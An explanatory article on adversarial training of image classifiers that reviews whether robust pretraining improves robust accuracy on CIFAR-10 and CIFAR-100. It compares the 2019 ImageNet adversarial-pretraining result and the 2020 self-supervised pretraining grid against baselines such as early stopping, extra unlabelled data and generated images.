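# Robust pretraining as a starting point for adversarial training on a new task

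## Adversarial training and its three possible starting points

Adversarial training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the answer. It is one of the few defences against such changes that have held up under strong attacks, but it takes several times the computation of ordinary training and seems to need more data. In ordinary training, people make up for a shortage of data or computation by starting from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large collection of images, and adapting it to the new task. Adversarial training can also start from a pretrained network, which may or may not have been adversarially trained itself. Since 2019, researchers have run experiments to find out whether starting from an adversarially trained (robust) network leads to higher accuracy under attack on the new task, or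 to the same accuracy with less computation, than starting from an ordinary pretrained network or from scratch.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes), classified a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the pixel values by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Nobody can see the difference, but GoogLeNet classified the new image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

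Goodfellow and colleagues used the network's gradient to choose the direction of the shift. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the prediction worse. Their fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction. They explain its success with a linear model. If the input has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the output moves by εmn, which grows with the size of the image even though no pixel value moves by more than ε.

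That limit ε is the perturbation budget. Most experiments on adversarial pretraining use 4/255 or 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 4 or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The largest change to any single value is called the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation.

### The objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with a min-max problem:

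$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its true label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

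1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
2. Run the perturbed image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that has strayed further than ε from the original image (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are done.

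Steps 3 and 4 combine into $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$, where Π is the projection. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed images, using their true labels, and discards the images. It attacks the next batch against the new weights.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. A single large step takes much less computation, but at this budget the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces, and PGD still fooled them.

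### What a training step costs

An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network to get the prediction and one backward pass to get the gradient. Each attack step also takes one of each. With K attack steps plus the weight update, there are K+1 pairs of passes, so Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training takes roughly K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same count and adds that the total may be higher because adversarial training can need more epochs (passes through the training set).

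The K+1 rule slightly overestimates training time. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, which is about seven times as long rather than the predicted eight. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give the likely reason in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A normal backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations. The attack doesn't need weight gradients, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as one forward pass. An ordinary update is therefore equivalent to three forward passes, and an attack step to two. For the common recipe with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward passes, which is nine times the compute of an ordinary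 update instead of eleven.

Some variants are faster. Shafahi and colleagues' method computes the image and weight gradients in the same backward pass, and it reached similar robustness in about the time of ordinary training. Ten attack steps per update is still common on CIFAR-10, however.

### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' objective trains on perturbed images only, and the resulting networks lose accuracy on unaltered ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss that makes the exchange adjustable. They named it TRADES, and in its usual form it is

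$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and penalises any difference between the prediction for the clean image and the prediction for its worst neighbour. The true label does not appear in the second term at all.

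The weight β controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 (a fairly small convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. A common choice is β = 6, which *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses for its TRADES runs. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm begins by initialising the network either at random or from a pretrained configuration, and the later steps are the same in both cases.

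### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. An attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A stronger attack can only lower the measured figure, which is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is named. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

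Running PGD for more steps does not fully solve the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found several ways in which PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. The fixed step size may suit one model and not another. With the usual cross-entropy loss, when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. On one published defence, Croce and Hein showed that dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

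Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, is also gradient-based. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it measured robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure.

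The correction is usually much smaller for models with standard adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one point for a 40-step PGD attack, which still matters when two backbones differ by only a point or two.

### Pretraining, backbones and heads

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone g turns an image x into a list of features, and the head h, a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class, so the whole network is h(g(x)). Pretraining means training the backbone on a large dataset before the new task. For the new task, we keep the backbone and replace the head with one that has the right number of classes.

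Supervised pretraining uses labelled images, most often ImageNet. Self-supervised pretraining uses unlabelled images and creates a task from them, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated or filling in a missing patch. Image-text pretraining, of which CLIP is the best-known example, trains the network to match pictures with their captions. All three are standard pretraining as long as no attack alters the images. Robust pretraining adds an attack to the training loop. It can also work without labels, because the attack can maximise the loss of the self-supervised task instead of a classification loss.

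Fine-tuning adapts the backbone to the new task. Adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training on the target task that starts from pretrained weights. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing trains only the head and keeps the backbone fixed. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a middle option that keeps the original weights fixed and adapts the model by training a small number of new ones. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted between the existing ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds to a large weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. Prompt methods for image models add trainable vectors to the input and don't change the network.

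### Three starting points and two differences

Adversarial training on a target task can therefore start from random weights, from a standard backbone or from a robust backbone. Suppose that everything after the start is identical, and call the final robust accuracies R(random), R(standard) and R(robust). Two differences matter:

- gain from pretraining = R(standard) − R(random)
- gain from robust pretraining = R(robust) − R(standard)

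The first difference, R(standard) − R(random), measures the benefit of using any pretrained backbone. The second, R(robust) − R(standard), measures what the attack during pretraining adds, and only this one bears on whether robust pretraining is worth the extra computation. A study without a standard backbone can measure only their sum, R(robust) − R(random), so it can't separate the two effects. Three hypothetical studies illustrate this problem.

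| Invented study | R(random) | R(standard) | R(robust) | Gain from pretraining | Gain from robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 49% | 50% | 9 points | 1 point |
| B | 40% | 41% | 50% | 1 point | 9 points |
| C | 40% | 53% | 50% | 13 points | −3 points |

Without the R(standard) column, the three studies look the same, each showing a ten-point improvement over random weights. The column shows that robust pretraining adds little to standard pretraining in A, accounts for nearly all of the improvement in B, and gives a worse result than standard pretraining in C. This comparison can be missing in practice. The main table in the first adversarial pretraining result, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), has no row for adversarial training from a standard backbone. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues,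 2020) sets out a design that compares no pretraining, standard pretraining and adversarial pretraining.

### Why the start might matter, and why it might not

One reason to expect a benefit is that robust learning needs more data than standard learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model of data, and the gap holds for any training algorithm or type of classifier. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) shows that in this model a single labelled example can be enough to learn a linear classifier that does well on clean data, while a robust one takes on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55. Real images follow a more complicated distribution, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the size of the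 gap depends on the distribution. But poor robust generalization also occurs in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe wide networks that correctly classify 100% of the attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.8% of the attacked test images.

If the target dataset is too small for robust learning, pretraining on other images might make up the shortfall. This is a reason to use robust pretraining in particular only if resistance to perturbations learned on one set of images carries over to another.

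The other reason is that adversarial training can fail badly from a poor start. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under PGD training collapsed into predicting one fixed class for every image, though ordinary training worked on the same networks. They attribute the collapse to the networks' size, so this is only indirect evidence about starting weights. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It reports that adversarial fine-tuning from standard backbones sometimes ended near chance level, and that the networks began to learn the new task only in later epochs. A backbone whose features already withstand the attack might avoid that delay.

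Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so if it goes on long enough it may overwrite what the backbone learned in pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues recount a 2018 finding by He and others about ordinary training for object detection: ImageNet pretraining only sped up convergence, and networks that started from random weights caught up if they trained for long enough. If the same held for adversarial training, the gain from robust pretraining would shrink towards zero as the number of epochs grew. Robust pretraining could still save computation, since each epoch of adversarial training takes as much as several ordinary ones. But pretraining also takes computation, so there is a net saving only for someone who can download the backbone or reuse it on many tasks. Linear probing avoids the risk of overwriting because it keeps the backbone fixed.

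### What a fair comparison holds equal

The two differences can be attributed to the starting weights only if the architecture, the budget ε, the test attack and the training loss are all the same. Larger networks tend to be more robust whatever their starting weights. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' single network changed by more than four points between two versions of PGD, so a comparison that used different attacks could report a difference of that size as a gain. The training loss also matters, since β affects robust accuracy in TRADES.

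The number of epochs can change how much a robust backbone appears to help. If the backbone only gives a head start, a short run will show a large gain and a long run a small one, and both results will be correct. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that report more than one training length. Tuning effort also matters but is easier to overlook. A learning rate that suits random weights may ruin a pretrained backbone, so each starting point should have its own hyperparameter search. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tunes every configuration for this reason, whereas earlier robustness benchmarks applied one setting to all.

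Pretraining data is the hardest condition for studies to keep the same across backbones, because few people can afford to pretrain their own and most download what is available. The robust backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* were all pretrained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Many of its standard ones were pretrained on a much larger version with about 22,000 classes, or on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. When one of these standard backbones beats a robust one, the extra images may fully explain the difference.

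## Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet for CIFAR, 2019

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced adversarial pretraining in 2019 and reported that it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.6 points over the long-standing best result. Their pretrained network was trained on about 1.3 million more labelled images, from ImageNet, than the network that started from random weights, so the two differed in data as well as in starting weights. Within about a year, other groups had found two ways to get improvements of similar size without pretraining.

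He and others had found that ImageNet pretraining only saves training time. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for clean accuracy but ran the experiment to show that it doesn't hold for robustness.

### The experiment

The network was a Wide ResNet 28-10, which has 28 layers, ten times the usual number of channels and about 36 million weights. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained it adversarially on Downsampled ImageNet, the 1,000-class ImageNet with every photograph shrunk to 32×32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image. They then adversarially trained all the weights on the target dataset for only 5 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.001.

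The baseline was adversarial training from random weights for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell gradually. Training used a ten-step attack and testing used a 20-step PGD attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR. The target datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and so only 500 images per class.

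| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training from random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

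The CIFAR-10 result partly held up under stronger attacks. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then ran the 100-step attack with 1,000 random restarts, and accuracy on a sample of 1,000 test images fell to 52.9%. That is 7.1 points above the 45.8% baseline, which was measured only under a weaker attack.

### The side experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the pretrained backbone fixed and adversarially trained only the head. For CIFAR-10, the head has 640 inputs and ten outputs, so they trained about 6,400 of the network's 36 million weights. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than after adversarially training the whole network from random weights for 100 epochs. Most of that robustness must have come from features learned on ImageNet.

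Overlap between the datasets might have explained the transfer, because ImageNet has many classes of dogs, cats and birds, and CIFAR-10 has broader classes for the same animals. As a quick check, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the pretraining on a smaller network, a Wide ResNet 40-2. Robust accuracy was 1.04 points lower than for the same network pretrained on all the classes. They concluded that simply training on more natural images increases robustness. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is close to the rival explanation that the extra images caused the gain.

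The third finding is that pretraining with targeted attacks, or with no attack, did not provide substantial robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues state this but give no table or figures for it. They used untargeted attacks, unlike several earlier groups. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer and is therefore easier to resist.

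### What the comparison leaves open

The 11.6 points combine the gain from pretraining with the gain from making that pretraining robust. The paper's only evidence for separating the two is its remark about pretraining with no attack, which is hard to interpret. If the ordinary backbone also had only 5 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning at a low learning rate, that may have been too little for it to become robust. The remark could therefore be correct even if the two backbones would have become equally robust with longer fine-tuning.

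The saving in computation is also uncertain. Fine-tuning took five epochs, compared with 100 for training from random weights, but one epoch of Downsampled ImageNet contains as many images as 26 epochs of CIFAR. With the same number of attack steps, four epochs of adversarial pretraining would take about as much computation as the entire run from random weights. In other experiments in the paper, ordinary pretraining on Downsampled ImageNet lasted 100 epochs. If adversarial pretraining took that long too, the backbone would have to be reused on about 27 tasks of CIFAR's size to save computation overall.

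### A stronger baseline from random weights

The baseline of 45.8% was easy to improve. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training for too long lowers robust accuracy on test images, even as the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. They call this robust overfitting, and the remedy is to stop early and keep the network from around the peak.

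Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline has exactly the same clean and robust accuracies that Mądry and colleagues had published, so it probably suffered from the same problem. With early stopping, a Wide ResNet 28-10 trained from random weights reached 57.7% under the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports 58.2% for the adversarially pretrained network under the same attack. Early stopping of the baseline therefore removes most of the 11.6-point gap on CIFAR-10.

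Rice and colleagues chose the 57.7% checkpoint by its test accuracy, which inflates the figure, though probably only slightly. When they instead used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint, the result was only 0.2 points lower. The pretrained network may have benefited from early stopping too, because a five-epoch run has little time to overfit.

Pretraining may have helped more on CIFAR-100, where each class has few images. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint reached 28.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 33.5% for the pretrained network. But they used a much smaller network, so the comparison is loose.

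### Extra images without pretraining

Early stopping makes better use of the 50,000 target images. Another approach is to add more images to the adversarial training run itself. Carmon and colleagues did this with a method that they call robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use it to assign labels to a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a second network on both sets together with the TRADES loss.

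The first classifier only labels unaltered images, so it doesn't need to be robust. Carmon and colleagues took the extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was taken. Most of its images don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier to find the ones that do and took 50,000 for each class. They left out any that were close to a CIFAR-10 test image.

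With these 500,000 images, a Wide ResNet 28-10 reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest of several attacks. The published TRADES network, which had no extra images, scored 55.4%, and the adversarially pretrained network scored 57.4%. Clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for adversarial pretraining. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improved robustness only when training also included an attack.

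Half a million unlabelled images in the main run thus helped more than 1.3 million labelled ones in pretraining. Carmon and colleagues warn that the two results are "less directly comparable" because both the images and the training method differ. They also chose their images to resemble CIFAR-10, whereas the ImageNet images were not chosen that way. Neither group ran the cleaner test, which would use the same extra images for pretraining in one run and as additional training data in another.

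Labels on the extra training images don't seem to matter much. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with 73,000 main training images and 531,000 extra ones. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 75.3% with the main set alone, 86.0% with the extra images added unlabelled, and 86.4% with their true labels. In parallel work, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues also proved that, in Schmidt and colleagues' simple data model, the additional examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled.

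It is plausible that the ImageNet images helped in 2019 mainly as extra data, even though they are unlike those in CIFAR-10. Relevance does matter in Carmon and colleagues' theoretical model, where the number of relevant images needed grows by a factor of 1/α if only a fraction α of the extra images is relevant. On CIFAR-10, though, the same paper still found noticeable gains when half of the extra images were random ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) also reports substantially higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adding easily generated images from outside the dataset.

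Extra images also help when training is already stopped early. When Rice and colleagues added Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images to the adversarial training of a ResNet-18, its best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. None of the other remedies they tried, including weight penalties and two kinds of image augmentation, improved significantly on early stopping.

### Generated images

Later work replaced the extra photographs with synthetic ones from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used such images and no external dataset to reach 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, both higher than earlier work that had used external data.

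Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of the generated images. They trained the same vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. Accuracy under 40-step PGD rose by about 17 points, from 56.9% with CIFAR-10 alone to 73.6% with generated images alone and 73.8% with nine generated images to every real one.

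This result complicates "more data" as an explanation. The diffusion model in this recipe is trained on the target dataset itself, so its images add no new photographs. Wu and colleagues credit the generated images with preventing overfitting, which fits Rice and colleagues' account of what goes wrong on CIFAR-10. If they are right, the 1.3 million ImageNet images may have helped partly because the network couldn't memorise them as easily as CIFAR's 50,000.

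### The 2019 network in the current ranking

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, puts the adversarially pretrained network 60th on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 54.92%. Carmon and colleagues' network is 36th. These are some of the entries, all tested at a budget of about 8/255:

| Entry | Network | Images beyond CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
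| Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet 34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | Wide ResNet 34-20 | none | 53.42% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 1.3 million from ImageNet, in pretraining | 54.92% |
| Carmon and colleagues | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 59.53% |
| Wang and colleagues | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | Wide ResNet 70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
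| Bartoldson and colleagues | Wide ResNet 94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

Under AutoAttack, the pretrained network is still 1.5 points more accurate than Rice and colleagues' larger, early-stopped one, so pretraining may have helped a little on CIFAR-10. But later training methods have surpassed it without extra images. A 2020 method that also perturbs the network's weights during training reached 56.17% robust accuracy with a Wide ResNet 34-10.

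Every entry in the top ten either used generated images or built on a network that did. None of their descriptions mentions adversarial pretraining. Larger networks explain part of the progress, but the three Wide ResNet 28-10 entries in the table differ by more than 12 points at the same size. Their training methods also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the generated images.

On CIFAR-100, RobustBench ranks the 2019 network 32nd with 28.42% robust accuracy, five points below the figure originally reported under PGD attack. Wang and colleagues lead the list with 42.67%.

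The CIFAR-10 ranking has barely changed since 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 robust models in the ranking, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still places Bartoldson and colleagues first. Outside the ranking, Wu and colleagues report a higher figure, 74.97%, for a large vision transformer they trained for 10,000 epochs with 50 million generated images.

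Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may still rise by about 15 points. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that it will level off near 90%, regardless of computation. They also showed three team members the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would also be about 90%. People would fall short of 100% because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

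In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call training on diffusion-generated images arguably the most effective approach to date. They improve on it by also training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features. On ImageNet, they still start adversarial training from the pretrained weights of DINOv3, a self-supervised backbone with standard pretraining.

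## Self-supervised pretraining crossed with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, 2020

Chen and colleagues ran the comparison that was missing in 2019 by training adversarially on CIFAR-10 from random weights, from a standard backbone and from a robust one, so we can calculate both gains. They pretrained on the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, so extra images can't explain any improvement.

They concluded that robust pretraining mainly speeds up fine-tuning and raises robust accuracy by up to 3.83 points over starting from random weights. Compared with standard pretraining, however, including the attack during pretraining raised robust accuracy by 0.63 points with one pretraining task and lowered it by 0.55 and 1.33 points with the other two. It made no clear difference to fine-tuning speed.

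### The design

Chen and colleagues pretrained with three self-supervised tasks:

- **Selfie** hides some patches of an image, and the network has to pick the patch that belongs in a hidden position.
- **Rotation** turns an image by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle.
- **Jigsaw** cuts an image into patches and shuffles them, and the network has to predict which arrangement it is looking at. Chen and colleagues' published code uses 31 classes for this.

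During adversarial pretraining with Rotation, for example, PGD changes the pixels of a rotated image to make the network predict the wrong angle, and the network then trains on the changed image.

The first three blocks of the ResNet-50 started from the pretrained weights, while the last block and the head started from random ones. Partial fine-tuning froze the three pretrained blocks and trained the rest, so it trained more of the network than linear probing does. Both partial and full fine-tuning could be standard or adversarial.

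The main grid covers eight of the twelve possible combinations of three starting points and four kinds of fine-tuning. It omits partial fine-tuning on top of random blocks, where it would make little sense, but also on top of a standard backbone.

Every fine-tuning run lasted 100 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 30 and again at epoch 50. Chen and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD and tested with twenty-step PGD, with a budget of 8/255. They held out a tenth of the training images for validation and chose which epoch's network to report by clean accuracy. Each table cell below gives robust accuracy, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

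| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard, full | 0.00 / 94.24 | 0.00 / 94.24 | 0.00 / 94.24 |
| None | Adversarial, full | 47.22 / 84.72 | 47.22 / 84.72 | 47.22 / 84.72 |
| Standard | Standard, full | 0.00 / 95.09 | 0.00 / 95.45 | 0.00 / 93.93 |
| Standard | Adversarial, full | 50.42 / 85.56 | 50.95 / 86.66 | 50.94 / 85.18 |
| Adversarial | Standard, partial | 6.30 / 78.93 | 18.22 / 86.83 | 2.68 / 80.47 |
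| Adversarial | Adversarial, partial | 37.65 / 74.30 | 45.10 / 82.32 | 32.59 / 72.76 |
| Adversarial | Standard, full | 0.00 / 94.69 | 0.00 / 94.79 | 0.00 / 93.06 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, full | 51.05 / 86.02 | 50.40 / 85.66 | 49.61 / 84.50 |

### The two gains

The three rows with full adversarial fine-tuning give these differences in robust accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
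|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from pretraining | +3.20 | +3.73 | +3.72 |
| Gain from robust pretraining | +0.63 | −0.55 | −1.33 |
| Total over random weights | +3.83 | +3.18 | +2.39 |

The headline figure of 3.83 points is the total for Selfie, the best of the three tasks, and standard Selfie pretraining accounts for 3.20 of those points. With Rotation and Jigsaw, adversarial pretraining led to lower robust and clean accuracy than standard pretraining. The standard Rotation backbone came within 0.1 points of the best robust accuracy in the grid and had the highest clean accuracy of all the adversarially fine-tuned networks.

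The gains from robust pretraining are too small to trust individually. The grid has one figure per combination and no error bars. For adversarial Jigsaw pretraining, Chen and colleagues report 49.61% in the grid but 48.83% in a later table, a difference larger than the gain for Selfie. In a side experiment, they replaced the attack in pretraining with random smoothing, which adds random noise to the images. The Jigsaw result there is identical to the one for standard pretraining in clean accuracy, robust accuracy and epoch. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the −1.33 may be wrong.

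A similar experiment gives some idea of the noise. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) reports the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from random weights as 44.69% in one table and 44.01% in another. If runs normally differ this much, the signs of the Selfie and Rotation gains could be due to chance. The grid is still good evidence against a large benefit from robust backbones, since an advantage of three or four points would have stood out.

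The gain from ordinary pretraining is larger and appears with all three tasks, but the random-weights baseline may be too low. Its checkpoint comes from epoch 99, almost fifty epochs after the last cut in the learning rate, whereas the networks with pretrained weights and full adversarial fine-tuning come from epochs 45 to 60. The baseline may therefore have lost more accuracy to robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues repeated the TRADES experiment, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. Choosing checkpoints by clean accuracy does not prevent this loss.

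Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained from random weights with early stopping, reached 53.3%. This is higher than any single network Chen and colleagues report, even though a ResNet-18 is much smaller than a ResNet-50. The training recipes differ, so this doesn't prove that pretraining was useless. But the gain of three to four points from pretraining might shrink a lot if the best checkpoints from each run were compared.

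### Does robust pretraining speed up fine-tuning?

The claim about speed rests on the epoch of the selected checkpoint in each run with full adversarial fine-tuning:

| Pretraining | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Standard | 60 | 45 | 46 |
| Adversarial | 50 | 46 | 48 |

Taken at face value, the results show that pretraining saves about half of the epochs. Whatever its true size, this saving comes from pretraining in general, because standard pretraining saves almost as many epochs as adversarial pretraining. Compared with the standard backbone, the robust one needed ten fewer epochs with Selfie, one more with Rotation and two more with Jigsaw.

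The saving itself is doubtful. All the runs lasted 100 epochs, so an entry of 46 means that the best checkpoint came at epoch 46, not that training ended there. Anyone following the same procedure would have had to train well past that epoch to know it was the best. The timing of the best checkpoint also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The peak in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues observed comes right after the first learning-rate cut, and smoother schedules flatten it. Five of the six pretrained checkpoints lie between epochs 45 and 50, at or just before the second cut, so the schedule may have determined their timing as much as the starting weights did.

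Chen and colleagues write that they picked networks by clean accuracy, but the caption of their summary chart says the epoch counts are for the best robust accuracy, so it isn't clear which the counts measure. The counts also vary a good deal from run to run. In a further experiment with adversarial pretraining on 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 images, the selected checkpoints came from epochs 42, 61 and 55, showing no trend with the number of images.

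A direct test of speed would train from each starting point on a short schedule of perhaps 25 epochs, with the learning-rate cuts moved earlier to match, and compare the final robust accuracies. It would also have to count the computation for pretraining, which is several times higher with an attack. The checkpoints came at about the same epochs after both kinds of pretraining, so the 2020 experiment gives no reason to spend the extra computation for the sake of speed.

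### What full fine-tuning does to a robust backbone

The adversarially pretrained blocks contained usable robustness. When Chen and colleagues froze the Rotation blocks and adversarially trained only the rest of the network, robust accuracy was 45.10%, about two points below that of a whole network adversarially trained from random weights. When they used standard training for the remaining layers instead, robust accuracy was still 18.22%.

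This robustness was lost after standard full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy was 0% with all three tasks, the same as for networks trained without any attacks, while clean accuracy was between 93% and 95%. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) cite this result in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* as their reason for leaving standard full fine-tuning out of their experiments on contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to match different views of the same image.

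Chen and colleagues infer that adversarial fine-tuning accounts for most of the final robustness. It was necessary when they trained all the weights, but we can't split the robustness into separate contributions from pretraining and fine-tuning, because the effect of each depends on the other.

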